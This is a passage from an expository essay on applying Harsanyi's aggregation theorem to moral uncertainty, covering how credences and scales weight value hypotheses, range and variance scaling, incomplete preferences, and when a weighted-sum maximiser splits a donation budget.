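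Andrew Sepielli objects that this kind of argument is circular, because it derives the comparisons between hypotheses from the agent's ranking and so assumes that the agent maximises expected value. Riedener answers that the axioms exclude caution and My Favourite Theory before anyone defines a comparison. The definition adds only that sᵢ measures how much is at stake under hypothesis i, and isn't an extra weight given to a favoured hypothesis on top of its credence. This seems right, though it leaves open what the scales should be.

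### Is the Pareto condition safer for hypotheses than for people?

When applied to people, the Pareto condition can conflict with a concern for equality, as Ann and Bob's coin tosses showed. Riedener takes his example from Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve. Two people can either get 20 units of well-being each for certain or toss a coin that gives one of them 31 and the other 10. The toss gives each person an expected 20.5 units, so the Pareto condition favors it, even though it is certain to leave one person much worse off than the other.

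Now the agent is weighing two equally likely hypotheses about which values are right, instead of two people. One action is worth 20 under both hypotheses, and another is worth 31 under one and 10 under the other. The gap between 31 and 10 is not unfair to anyone, because a hypothesis, unlike a person, can't be made worse off.

Riedener can find only one other reason to prefer the safe action, aversion to risk, and he argues that it doesn't count against the Pareto condition. If the agent applies its caution to the expected value under each hypothesis, as in the square-root example, it still satisfies the condition. It violates the condition only if it applies the caution to the value of each final outcome, but then it can choose an option that it is certain is worse. Suppose it is certain of one hypothesis and has to choose between a sure 20 and a coin toss between 31 and 10. The toss is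 better under that hypothesis, with an expected value of 20.5, but a sufficiently cautious agent takes the sure 20.

The same point supports the condition more generally. Someone who overrides a group's unanimous preferences can appeal to a value, such as equality, that none of those preferences expresses. An agent unsure about values can't do this, because if equality among people might matter, it should already be good under some of the agent's hypotheses. Once the hypotheses cover everything the agent thinks might matter, an option that is worse under all of them is worse in every way the agent takes seriously.

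Riedener also considers people who agree on a bet only because they have different beliefs, such as when one is certain it will rain and the other is certain it will snow. This can't happen with value hypotheses, because the agent, rather than each hypothesis, supplies the probabilities of the outcomes.

### The same formula from treating values as an unknown fact

A more direct way to reach the weighted sum is to treat the right hypothesis as one more thing the agent doesn't know, like tomorrow's weather, and take the expectation over it. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend a rule of this kind as their default. The agent maximises what they call expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it.

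In Red's case, helping Blue scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1, and helping the animal scores 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. Red should therefore help the animal, even though Red thinks animals probably don't matter. The result depends on the scales. If we halve every number under the equal hypothesis, helping Blue scores 0.85 and helping the animal scores 0.75, so Red should help Blue. The direct route assumes that correct scales exist, whereas Riedener's theorem derives them from the agent's ranking.

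Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, point out that the direct route is closer to Harsanyi's impartial-observer argument than to his aggregation theorem. The observer has some probability of becoming each person, just as the agent has some credence in each hypothesis, whereas the weights in the aggregation theorem are only coefficients. Some standard objections to the observer argument lose their force here. The agent doesn't have to turn complete ignorance into equal probabilities, since it can have whatever credences its evidence supports. It also doesn't have to imagine being someone else, because its uncertainty is real.

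### The averaged utility function

If the chances of the outcomes don't depend on which hypothesis is right, we can rearrange the sum. Let q(x) be the probability that an action leads to outcome x. Then

Σᵢ pᵢ sᵢ Σₓ q(x) uᵢ(x) = Σₓ q(x) [Σᵢ pᵢ sᵢ uᵢ(x)].

The expression in square brackets is a single utility function of outcomes, the credence-weighted average of the hypotheses' utilities on the common scale. If no further evidence about values can arrive, the agent therefore acts exactly like one that is certain of this averaged function. Red, for instance, makes the same choices between lotteries over outcomes as someone who has no moral doubts and believes that an animal's pain matters 30% as much as equally severe human pain, even though Red has no credence in the 30% view.

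Unlike a counterpart that is certain of its values, an agent that can still learn about values has reason to give something up for evidence and to keep its options open until the evidence arrives. For example, if Red could find out the truth before using the pill, the expected score would rise from 1.5 to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2.

### Expected value of what?

So far, the value of a lottery under each hypothesis has been the expected value of its outcome. Dietrich and Jabarian show that without this assumption, "maximise expected value" can mean several different things. An agent can assess value ex post, by what each outcome is worth once all uncertainty is resolved, or ex ante, by what the prospect is worth while things are still uncertain. It faces this choice separately for uncertainty about outcomes and uncertainty about values.

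In one example, an agent gives equal credence to two hypotheses about which values are right. Option 1 has a certain outcome, worth 4 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other. Option 2 is a coin toss between an outcome worth 4 under both and an outcome worth 0 under both. Both hypotheses are risk-averse, so the toss is worth 1 under each instead of its expected value of 2.

| What the agent averages | Option 1 | Option 2 |
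|---|---|---|
| The value of the whole lottery under each hypothesis (the standard version) | 2 | 1 |
| The value of each outcome under each hypothesis (fully ex post) | 2 | 2 |
| The value each hypothesis gives to the overall prospect of getting 4 or 0, whatever the source of the uncertainty (fully ex ante) | 1 | 1 |
| The value of the prospect that remains once the outcome is known but the right hypothesis is not (the reverse version) | 1 | 2 |

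The standard version penalises risk about outcomes but not risk about values, and the reverse version does the opposite. The fully ex ante version penalises both, and the fully ex post version penalises neither. Dietrich and Jabarian prove that all versions agree on every option if and only if the agent is certain that the value of a lottery is the expected value of its outcome.

Even if every hypothesis satisfies the VNM axioms, a Harsanyi sum can rank options differently from the standard version. Suppose each hypothesis ranks lotteries by the expected square root of value, which satisfies the axioms. The toss between 4 and 0 is then worth only 1, because its expected square root is ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1, the same as for a sure 1. The VNM utilities are the square roots, so an equally weighted Harsanyi sum gives both options an expected utility of 1 and treats them as equally good, whereas the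 standard version prefers option 1.

The disagreement arises because the standard version violates independence. Take another certain outcome, worth 0 under the hypothesis where option 1 is worth 4, and 4 under the other. Its score under the standard version is 2, the same as option 1's. But a coin toss between these two outcomes has an even chance of being worth 4 or 0 under each hypothesis, so its score is only 1. Independence requires a mixture of two equally good options to be as good as either. An agent that accepts Harsanyi's axioms must therefore average VNM utilities, even if it believes the true amount of value is something else.

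Riedener avoids the problem by using "value" to mean VNM utility for any hypothesis that satisfies the axioms, so all the versions agree. Dietrich and Jabarian side with Amartya Sen, who argued against Harsanyi that VNM utility need not measure value. They add that a theory of how to act when unsure about values shouldn't assume the agent is sure that it does. That is a fair complaint about the phrase "expected value", but it doesn't affect the theorem, which concerns only how the agent ranks lotteries.

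### Only one hypothesis can be right

Each person's well-being is real and gives a group reason to care about it, but rival accounts of what is good can't all be right, and it is less clear why an agent should give any weight to a false one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several philosophers who conclude that an agent's credences in moral principles don't affect what it ought to do. Brian Weatherson argues that acting on such credences shows a fetish for doing the right thing, whatever it is, rather than concern for what actually matters. Elizabeth Harman argues that if moral beliefs affected what people ought to do, moral ignorance would excuse wrongdoing, and she denies that it does.

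The usual reply is that the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is false. Frank Jackson's example of a doctor with three drugs shows why this matters when the uncertainty is about facts. One drug will relieve a skin complaint without curing it. Of the other two, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. She should prescribe the first drug, although she is certain that it isn't the best one. The possibility that a drug is lethal should affect her choice even if that drug is in fact the cure.

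Weatherson and Harman can answer that moral uncertainty is different. But then they can only advise Red to act on the true principle, which doesn't help because Red doesn't know what it is. Abelard Podgorski has a further argument for cases where an agent's moral and factual beliefs depend on each other. In these cases, rules that ignore the agent's moral beliefs sometimes recommend an act that is certain to be morally worse than an available alternative.

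### Moral views with no VNM utility

A more serious limitation is that some moral views don't satisfy the axioms. An absolute prohibition on killing an innocent person is one example. If even the smallest chance of killing is worse than giving up any benefit, however large, then continuity fails and no VNM utility function represents the view.

One reply is to model the prohibition by capping benefits. Suppose good consequences can add at most 1 to an option's utility, while killing an innocent person subtracts 10. Certain killing is then never permissible, but a risk of killing just under 10% can be permissible if the benefits are large enough. Many people would welcome this, since a ban on any risk of killing would rule out driving. However, it changes the view being modelled, and the cap makes the agent extremely averse to risk as the benefits approach it.

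Sven Ove Hansson and Sergio Tenenbaum, among others, doubt that any approach based on expected utility can capture such views. On some of these views, a reckless act that happens to harm nobody is still worse than a safe one, because it may have violated someone's rights. The value of an outcome then depends on how likely the other outcomes were, which expected utility theory doesn't allow. We could include the recklessness in the description of the outcome, but then we would lose the ability to mix outcomes freely in lotteries, which the theorem requires.

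Riedener accepts that his theorem doesn't cover views that violate the axioms. An agent certain of such a view should presumably rank options as the view does, so its ranking will violate the axioms too. Even a small credence in the view can make the agent's ranking violate them. He also doubts that every pair of hypotheses is precisely comparable. If one hypothesis values only beauty and another only welfare, there may be no exact amount of beauty under the first that balances a given gain in welfare under the second. The agent's ranking would then be incomplete, and Riedener proves a further theorem that doesn't require completeness.

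Other views only rank options, without implying how much better one is than another. If such a view also ranks lotteries in accordance with the axioms, those rankings determine a VNM utility function, even if the view's defenders have never mentioned numbers. But a view with no implications about risk, such as a bare ordering of honesty above kindness and kindness above pleasure, doesn't determine a utility function, so Harsanyi's theorem gives no support to adding utilities in these cases. MacAskill and colleagues propose maximising expected choiceworthiness where views supply comparable quantities and using other rules where they don't. Where views supply only rankings, MacAskill and colleagues treat the decision as a voting problem, with the views as voters.

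## What settles how much each party counts?

Harsanyi's theorem proves that weights exist but puts almost no limits on their size. A combined preference that counts Ann's utility a million times as heavily as Bob's satisfies strong Pareto, and so does one that counts them equally.

Even if we know the combined preference completely, we may not be able to infer the weights. If Ann and Bob share a utility function u and the combined utility is 2u, weights of 1.99 and 0.01 fit as well as 1 and 1, so we can't tell whether the two are treated as equals or Bob is nearly ignored. The difference has no effect while they agree, but it matters if Bob's tastes change. If their preferences are instead exactly opposed, we can infer only which of them counts for more. Weights of 2 and 1 produce the same ranking as weights of 100 and 1, because in both cases the combined ranking matches Ann's.

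The independent prospects condition rules out both cases and makes the weights unique up to a common factor, but the weights still depend on the units of the parties' utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that we can change the units to build each weight into that party's utilities, and then write the combination as a plain sum. So saying that Ann and Bob have equal weights means nothing until we fix the units.

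### Credence and scale

The weight of a value hypothesis is the agent's credence in it multiplied by its scale. Suppose an agent has 90% credence in hypothesis H and 10% in hypothesis K. One option is worth 1 under H and 0 under K, and the other is the reverse. If the scales are equal, the options score 0.9 and 0.1, and the agent follows H. If K's scale is 100 times as large, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1 × 100 = 10, and the agent follows K.

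K now determines almost every choice. Before we multiply by 100, K ranges from 0 to 1, and a difference of more than 0.09 on that scale outweighs H's entire range. Even if the agent's credence in K falls to 1%, K still has the larger weight, 1 against 0.99 for H. Philosophers call this fanaticism. It isn't obviously a mistake, since people rightly evacuate a building that has a 10% chance of collapsing. But engineers can explain why a collapse is so much worse than a wasted afternoon, whereas it is hard to say where the factor of 100 comes from.

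We can't infer the agent's credences and scales from its choices, because the choices depend only on the ratio of the weights, which is 10 to 0.9, or about 11 to 1. An agent with 92% credence in K and equal scales has the same ratio and makes the same choices. An observer couldn't tell which agent thinks K is unlikely but far more important than H, and which thinks K is probable and no more important than H. Watching how the agents respond to evidence about values doesn't help either, because evidence that doubles the odds of K doubles the ratio for both.

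Decision theorists face the same problem when utilities depend on the state of the world. Someone who bets on rain may think rain likely, or may have more use for money when it rains. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* uses this connection to show that the problem is specific to weighted sums. Suppose the combined utility is half of Ann and Bob's average utility plus half of whichever utility is lower. An extra unit for Bob then adds 0.75 while he is below Ann, but only 0.25 once he is above her. The change marks the point where the two are equally well off, so we can use the combined ranking to put their utilities on a common scale. A weighted sum has no such point, because an extra unit for Bob always adds the same amount. But Mononen's rule violates independence for the combined preference, so anyone who accepts Harsanyi's axioms needs another way to determine the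 weights.

### Equal weights from impartiality

For people, the obvious answer is that everybody should count equally. Harsanyi's theorem can't express this, because it covers only one fixed set of utility functions, which social choice theorists call a profile. If Bob's tastes change, the theorem has to be applied again, and the new weights can be unrelated to the old ones. Bob could have a weight of 1 while he prefers bananas and 0.001 once he prefers coconuts. Sen objected that this isn't utilitarianism, because under utilitarianism a person's weight doesn't depend on what they want.

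Mongin (1994) answers this objection in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* with a multi-profile version of the theorem. He considers a rule that assigns a ranking of lotteries to every possible profile of VNM utility functions. Each ranking must satisfy the VNM axioms and Pareto indifference, and the order of two lotteries may depend only on the parties' utilities for those two. If there are at least three outcomes, the same weights must apply to every profile, and they are unique up to a common factor. Adding anonymity, the requirement that swapping Ann's and Bob's utility functions leaves the ranking unchanged, makes the weights equal.

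However, Mongin's rule starts from utility numbers instead of preferences, so an equally weighted sum still depends on the unit we choose for Bob, as it did with the strawberry. Mongin proves that if the ranking must ignore changes of unit and also satisfy strong Pareto and the condition about pairs of lotteries, then one party is a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail. Equal weights are therefore useful only if we can already express the parties' utilities in a common unit.

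Harsanyi thought that people compare utilities between people all the time. His example in a dictionary entry, *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), is someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who wonders which friend would enjoy it most. The giver needs to know only how much the concert would add to each friend's happiness, not which friend is happier overall. Adding utilities likewise requires comparing only gains and losses, whereas Rawls's rule of helping the worst off requires comparing levels.

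To explain how such comparisons are possible, Harsanyi supposed that a person's utility depends on their circumstances and on psychological traits produced by genes, education and experience. The same psychological laws apply to everyone, so differences in taste come from differences in traits. We know little about these laws, and our estimates will often be wrong, especially for people from other cultures. But Harsanyi argued that a comparison can be mistaken without being meaningless. He admitted that we may be unable to judge some cases, such as whether admirers of very esoteric abstract art really enjoy it or deceive themselves.

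Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) look for the common unit in choices instead. They develop the economist Francis Edgeworth's 1881 suggestion that the unit should be the just noticeable difference, the smallest change a person can detect. This lets them compare people using consumer choices alone, but it seems to favour those who notice smaller differences. A wine taster who can tell twenty grades apart would count as having more at stake in the choice of wine than a guest who can tell only three, even if the guest enjoys the wine just as much.

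Neither approach works for value hypotheses. Hypotheses have no shared psychology and can't notice anything. An agent also shouldn't be impartial between them, since it has more reason to follow a probable hypothesis than an improbable one. The agent needs a common scale for the hypotheses, so that its credence in each one can determine how much that hypothesis counts.

### Reading the comparison off the ranking

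John Broome reverses the order of explanation in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Harsanyi's axioms imply that some choice of units makes the combined utility a plain sum. Broome proposes that comparing one person's good with another's means measuring both in these units. On his view, when we judge that a benefit to Ann counts for more than one to Bob, we are also judging that it is the greater benefit. Riedener similarly derives his scales for comparing value across hypotheses from the agent's ranking.

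This approach is attractive because it needs no source of comparisons outside ethics. Some critics suspect that the theorem assumes the very comparisons it is supposed to deliver. Mongin reports that Broome traces this assumption to completeness, because a combined preference that ranks every pair of outcomes must also rank pairs where Ann does better in one and Bob does better in the other. The premises assume that *some* comparison is possible, and the theorem adds that it must take the form of a sum. Mongin thinks the assumption is spread across several premises, but agrees that the argument shows something.

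A more damaging problem is that, on Broome's account, we can't criticise a ranking for neglecting anybody. If the combined preference counts Ann's banana 100 times as heavily as Bob's, the account implies that Ann benefits 100 times as much from hers as Bob does from his. The account also doesn't help an agent that hasn't yet formed a ranking decide how much each hypothesis should count.

In *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022), Jacob Nebel defends Harsanyi's claim that the theorem doesn't require such comparisons. Nebel treats the weights as constants with units, like those in physics, so the weighted sum doesn't compare one person's well-being with another's. A shop adds up a bill in a similar way, using a price per kilo of apples and a price per litre of milk, without having to say whether a kilo is more than a litre. This removes the circularity, but someone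 still has to set the weights, and "equal weights" becomes meaningless, just as it is meaningless to ask whether a kilo of apples equals a litre of milk.

### Common ground, range and variance

When hypotheses agree about part of what matters, we can use that part to fix the scale. Red's two hypotheses share a unit because both count the relief of Blue's mild pain as 1. But the result can depend on which shared part we choose. Suppose an agent has 50% credence that an animal's pain matters a tenth as much as a human's, and 50% credence that it matters twice as much, perhaps because the animal can't know the pain will end. If human pain is worth 1 under both hypotheses, animal pain is worth ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 2 = 1.05 on average, so the agent should help the animal. If animal pain is worth 1 under both, human pain is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0.5 = 5.25 on average, so the agent should help the human.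 The two calculations use the same credences and the same ratios within each hypothesis, and differ only in which pain is set to 1.

Statistical scaling does not require common ground between hypotheses. Range scaling, one such method, sets each hypothesis's worst option to 0 and its best to 1. In the example of H and K, this restores the scores of 0.9 and 0.1, so K no longer outweighs H just because its numbers are larger.

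Range scaling does so by ignoring the stakes. On the original scales, Red helped the animal. If we scale both of Red's hypotheses from 0 to 1 over the two options, helping Blue scores 0.7 and helping the animal scores 0.3, so Red helps Blue. The answer would be the same whether the animal's pain was five times or five million times as bad as Blue's. In general, with only two options, range scaling makes the agent choose the one it thinks is more likely to be better.

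MacAskill and colleagues favour scaling hypotheses to the same variance when there is no other way to compare them. Variance measures how far a hypothesis's utilities typically lie from their average, so it reflects all the options instead of just the best and worst. For example, if there are ten options, hypothesis P might assign 1 to five of them and 0 to the rest, while hypothesis Q assigns 1 to one option and 0 to the other nine. Range scaling treats the gap between 0 and 1 as equally important under both. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is 0.5 for P and 0.3 for Q. Dividing by it makes the gap 2 under P and about 3.3 under Q. Q therefore counts for more in choices between its favoured option and any other, which compensates for its lack of influence on choices among the other nine.

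Variance scaling depends on how we count the options, which is a weakness. If we describe Q's favourite option as nine slightly different ones, Q assigns 1 to half of the eighteen options, its standard deviation rises to 0.5, and the gap shrinks to 2. My Favourite Theory had a similar problem with dividing hypotheses. When there are only two options, variance scaling also ignores the stakes and gives Red the same answer as range scaling.

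### Range scaling from Arrow's axioms

Peitler and Schlag derive range scaling for people from axioms close to Arrow's. They begin with five requirements on a rule that ranks the options on a menu, meaning those that are currently available:

- The ranking satisfies the VNM axioms.
- It satisfies strong Pareto.
- It satisfies anonymity, so it doesn't matter who has which preferences.
- It doesn't depend on anyone's preferences about options outside the menu (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
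- Removing some options from the menu doesn't change the ranking of the rest (menu independence).

No rule satisfies all five. Peitler and Schlag argue that one of the last two has to be given up, because each can exclude information that matters. They borrow an example from David Pearce about five kindergarten children. Under option x, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five prefer x, but their preferences between x and y don't show how little they would lose under y. To see that, we have to compare an extra toy with an outcome that neither option gives them, such as being the child who dies.

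Peitler and Schlag therefore weaken either requirement so that it covers only "comparable" options. An option is comparable to a set of others if each party is indifferent between it and some lottery over that set, though the lottery can differ from party to party. If they weaken menu independence, the only rule left is to scale each party's utilities from 0 to 1 over the menu and add them. If they instead weaken the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the only rule left is the same except that utilities are scaled over all possible options, available or not. Both results assume at least 2n + 4 possible options for n parties.

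The proof relies on menus where each option is best for one party and worst for everyone else. Anonymity and the other axioms imply that all these options are equally good. Moving from Ann's favourite to Bob's takes Ann from the top of her utility range to the bottom, and Bob from the bottom of his to the top. Since the two options are equally good, the two ranges must count equally.

Under the menu rule, adding an option that nobody chooses can change which of the others is best. In the table below, Y has the highest sum when W is unavailable. W is much worse for party 2 than any other option, so adding it pushes party 2's other utilities close together near the top of the scale. This effectively halves party 2's weight, and X then has the highest sum.

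| Option | Party 1 | Party 2 without W | Sum without W | Party 2 with W | Sum with W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| W | 0.5 | – | – | 0 | 0.5 |

Whoever controls the menu can thus reduce a party's influence by adding an option that is very bad for that party. The menu rule also gives the wrong answer in the kindergarten example. When only x and y are available, x scores 4 and y scores 1, so the rule chooses x and the fifth child dies.

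The rule that uses all possible options gets this case right. If each child could have been the one to die, losing a toy might lower a child's utility only from 1 to 0.999, so y scores nearly 5 and x scores 4. But someone has to decide which options are possible, and a utility function with no upper or lower limit has no finite range to scale. The second problem especially affects value hypotheses, since some, such as the view that each additional happy life adds the same amount of good, have no best outcome.

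Peitler and Schlag's market example shows that the choice of scale can change which option ranks higher. A firm sells to students and adults. If it can charge them different prices, students gain $10,000 from their purchases and adults gain $61,250. With a single price, the gains are $2,500 and $80,000. The total in dollars is higher with the single price, at $82,500 compared with $71,250. But suppose each group's gain is measured on a scale from 0, for no gain, to 1, for the gain it would get at a price of zero. Separate prices then give both groups 0.25, while the single price gives students about 0.06 and adults about 0.33. On this scale, separate prices score higher if there are equally many students and adults, but the single price scores higher if students make up less than about 29% of the customers.

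Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu rule for bargaining, where a fair share depends on what is achievable, and the other rule for public policy. They warn that a planner who can tailor the context to each case could justify almost any choice.

### Agents with no settled weights

If none of these methods is convincing, an agent may have no exact weights. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) extends the theorem to such agents by dropping the completeness axiom. It represents a preference by a set of utility functions rather than one. One lottery is at least as good as another only if every function gives it at least as high an expected utility. Otherwise, the two may be unranked.

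If party 1's weight can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, with party 2 getting the rest, the agent doesn't rank the earlier outcomes A (1, 0) and B (0, 1), because A is better when party 1's weight is above 0.5 and worse when it is below. But the agent prefers a coin toss between A and B to M (0.4, 0.4), because the toss is worth 0.5 and M is worth 0.4 whatever the weight. The wider the range of weights, the fewer lotteries the agent can rank. If every non-negative weight is allowed, it ranks two lotteries only when the parties don't disagree about them.

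The parties may be undecided too. Danan and colleagues show that if the combined preference respects unanimous rankings, then, under a technical condition, each of its utility functions is a weighted sum that uses one function from each party's set. The weights are even further from unique than before, and we can't always separate them from the utilities. In one example, party 2 has two utility functions, and one has a weight of ¼ in the combined preference while the other has a weight of ¾. How much party 2 counts depends on which of its utility functions we use.

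Danan and colleagues require only that each combined utility function comes from some combination of the parties' functions, so the combined preference can leave out other combinations. Suppose two people are both undecided between valuing only jobs and valuing only clean air. A planner could rank policies by jobs alone without contradicting any ranking they both agree on, even though neither person has chosen jobs over clean air.

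Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, rule this out with a further condition. If no party considers one lottery at least as good as another, the combined preference must not rank it at least as good either. Suppose some people prefer policy A to policy B and the rest can't compare them. The usual Pareto conditions don't apply, because not everyone ranks the policies. But nobody considers B at least as good as A, so under the further condition the combined preference can't rank B at least as good as A.

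They prove that, if all the parties' utility functions agree that one outcome is better than another, the condition holds exactly when every combination of the parties' functions appears in some weighted sum in the combined set. The planner must therefore keep considering both jobs and clean air. If the planner also respects unanimous rankings, and all the parties have the same set of utility functions, the planner must adopt that set too, apart from changes of zero and unit. The condition doesn't fix the weights, which can be any non-negative numbers that aren't all zero. When the parties have no doubts, a combined preference that copies one party's preference satisfies the condition.

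## When does an agent that maximises a weighted sum compromise?

Suppose an agent with money to spend gives hypothesis H a weight of 0.6 and hypothesis K a weight of 0.4, and each hypothesis assigns value only to spending on its own cause. If both utilities are linear in money, the agent spends all of it on H's cause rather than splitting it between the two.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe a similar case. Jane is giving away her fortune. She has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming pills is worth five times as much as a dollar for local soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a theory on which the reverse is true. If she gives d% of the money to deworming and the rest to soup kitchens, the score is

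0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d.

Each further percentage point for deworming adds 0.8 to the weighted sum, however much deworming already gets, so Jane maximises the sum by giving it everything. The sum is then 340, compared with 308 for a 60:40 split.

Kaczmarek and colleagues think Jane should split her donations 60:40, in line with her credences, and they treat the case as an objection to the weighted sum. They note that some large philanthropists seem to divide billions of dollars this way. But if Jane's credences are accurate, splitting puts less of her money behind the correct theory on average. Giving everything to deworming puts all of it there with probability 0.6, an average of 60%. A 60:40 split puts 60% of it there with probability 0.6 and 40% with probability 0.4, an average of 52%.

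Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, admits that people also split money when it looks like a mistake. Investors whose provider offers four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four-fifths into stocks. Lloyd reports that his intuition about moral uncertainty survives reflection much better than intuitions like these. Some of the appeal of his intuition may come from our experience of real causes, where the first dollars usually do more good than the last. Jane's example assumes this away, but when it is true, an agent that maximises a weighted sum can split the money too.

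### How curvature divides a budget

Let the budget be 1, and let x be the part that goes to H's cause. With linear utilities, the score is 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x, which is highest at x = 1.

Now suppose each hypothesis's utility is the square root of what its cause receives. The score is 0.6√x + 0.4√(1 − x). At the best split, moving a tiny amount of money from one cause to the other makes no difference, so the weighted marginal utilities are equal:

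0.6 / (2√x) = 0.4 / (2√(1 − x)).

Rearranging gives x/(1 − x) = (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25, so H's cause gets 0.692 and K's gets 0.308. This split scores 0.721, whereas giving everything to H's cause would score 0.6.

The same calculation works for a whole family of utility functions, those with marginal utility x^(−γ). The number γ measures curvature. It is 0 for linear utility and ½ for the square root, and the larger it is, the faster marginal utility falls. Setting 0.6x^(−γ) equal to 0.4(1 − x)^(−γ) gives

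x/(1 − x) = (0.6/0.4)^(1/γ).

| γ | H's cause | K's cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.983 | 0.017 |
| 0.5 (square root) | 0.692 | 0.308 |
| 1 (logarithm) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.551 | 0.449 |

K's cause gets a token amount if utility is slightly curved, and the split approaches 50:50 as the curvature increases. Only logarithmic utility divides the budget in proportion to the weights, which is why Kaczmarek and colleagues say the weighted sum supports proportional giving only by coincidence.

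### Sharing and gambling

A hypothesis that favours division also ranks a double-or-nothing bet below keeping the stake, because both rankings come from concave utility. This link with gambling shows why linear hypotheses never favour a compromise. If both hypotheses are linear, each ranks giving each cause half the budget equal to tossing a coin to decide which cause gets all of it. By Pareto indifference, the combined preference ranks them equal too. But the toss is a mixture of two extreme options, and by independence it can't be better than the better of the two, which is giving everything to H's cause. So an even split can't be better than that either. The same argument works for a 60:40 split, using a lottery with a 60% chance that H's cause gets everything.

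With square-root utilities, the even split is worth about 0.707 under each hypothesis and the coin toss is worth 0.5. The split also beats the toss by 0.207 in the combined score, because 0.6 × 0.207 + 0.4 × 0.207 = 0.207. The combined preference is exactly as cautious as the weighted average of the hypotheses.

Lloyd objects to a bargaining rule for moral uncertainty because it gives a cause more or less money depending on how risk-averse the theory behind it is. He sees no reason why risk aversion should matter when the outcomes are certain. The objection applies equally to the weighted sum, because Harsanyi's axioms require the agent to add VNM utilities, which reflect attitudes to risk. Someone who thinks that the amount of good is linear in money, but that we should be risk-averse about good, will therefore split the money between causes.

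Even with concave utility functions, the agent may give the whole of a small budget to one cause. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes how to train language models to be cautious with the resources they control, using the utility function −e^(−0.01x), where x is in dollars. Under this function, a double-or-nothing bet on $100 is worth the same as about $57 for certain, so the agent refuses it. A similar bet on $10 is worth about $9.50, so the agent is nearly risk-neutral over small sums. If both H and K have this utility function, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, H's cause gets about $70 of a $100 budget and $520 of a $1,000 budget. But it gets all of any budget below about $40, because marginal utility doesn't fall enough over that range to offset the difference in weights.

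Other people's spending has a similar effect. Suppose H and K both value the square root of *total* spending on their causes, and others have already spent 1,000 units on each. An agent with the same weights then gives everything to H's cause unless its budget exceeds 1,250 units. The utilities are therefore close to linear over the amounts that most donors to large causes control, even if they are strongly concave overall. Kaczmarek and colleagues assume linearity in another of their examples because Jane's wealth is small compared with global spending.

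### When only one hypothesis is concave

Suppose K has square-root utility and H has linear utility. If K's cause gets a share x of the budget and H's cause gets the rest, the score is 0.4√x + 0.6(1 − x). The marginal values are equal when 0.2/√x = 0.6, so x = 1/9. K has 40% of the weight, but its cause gets only 11% of the budget. This share gives K a third of its maximum utility, and any further money adds more to the score if it goes to H's cause.

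On the other hand, K's cause is funded first. It gets the whole budget if the budget is below 1/9, even though K has the smaller weight. With a budget of 100 and the same utility functions, K's cause still gets 1/9 of a unit, or about 0.1% of the total. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on the long-term future, makes a similar argument about societies vastly richer than ours. If such societies choose deliberately how to use their resources, most of those resources will go to the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly. These preferences may not be altruistic, since someone could simply want to own more and more galaxies.

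This result depends on keeping the same utility scales as the budget grows. If we rescale both utilities to run from 0 to 1 over the new budget, K's cause gets a ninth of the total again, or about 11 units out of 100. So the choice of scale, which is a problem for every weighted sum, also affects how far the agent compromises.

### Options that serve both hypotheses

So far, every unit spent on one cause has been a unit lost to the other. In this setting, an agent strictly prefers a compromise only if at least one hypothesis is concave over the amounts involved. But some options do well under two hypotheses at once, and then the agent can choose a compromise even if both hypotheses are linear.

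Suppose (1, 0) is best for H, (0, 1) is best for K, and a third option gives both the same utility. With weights of 0.6 for H and 0.4 for K, the better of the first two options scores 0.6, so the agent chooses the third if it gives H and K more than 0.6 each.

| Shared option | Score | Weights on H at which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| (0.55, 0.55) | 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
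| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | exactly 0.5, tied with both extremes |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | none |

Another case from Kaczmarek and colleagues shows that dividing money between two causes can be much worse than funding one that both theories value. Jane is now torn between total utilitarianism, which favours creating more happy people, and anti-natalism, which opposes creating new people. Funding a fertility programme is worth 10 under the first and −10 under the second, and funding contraception is the reverse. If she splits her money equally between them, the effects cancel out under both theories. Donating everything to malaria prevention is worth 3 under both. Kaczmarek and colleagues use a bargaining rule to recommend malaria prevention, but maximising the weighted sum can lead to the same choice. If total utilitarianism has a weight of 0.6 and anti-natalism 0.4, the fertility programme scores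 2 and malaria prevention scores 3. The fertility programme scores higher only if total utilitarianism's weight exceeds 0.65.

In a starker example from Lloyd, one option is worth 9 under both theories, while the best option under each theory is worth 10 under that theory and −10 under the other. An agent that maximises the weighted sum chooses the first option unless one theory has more than 95% of the weight.

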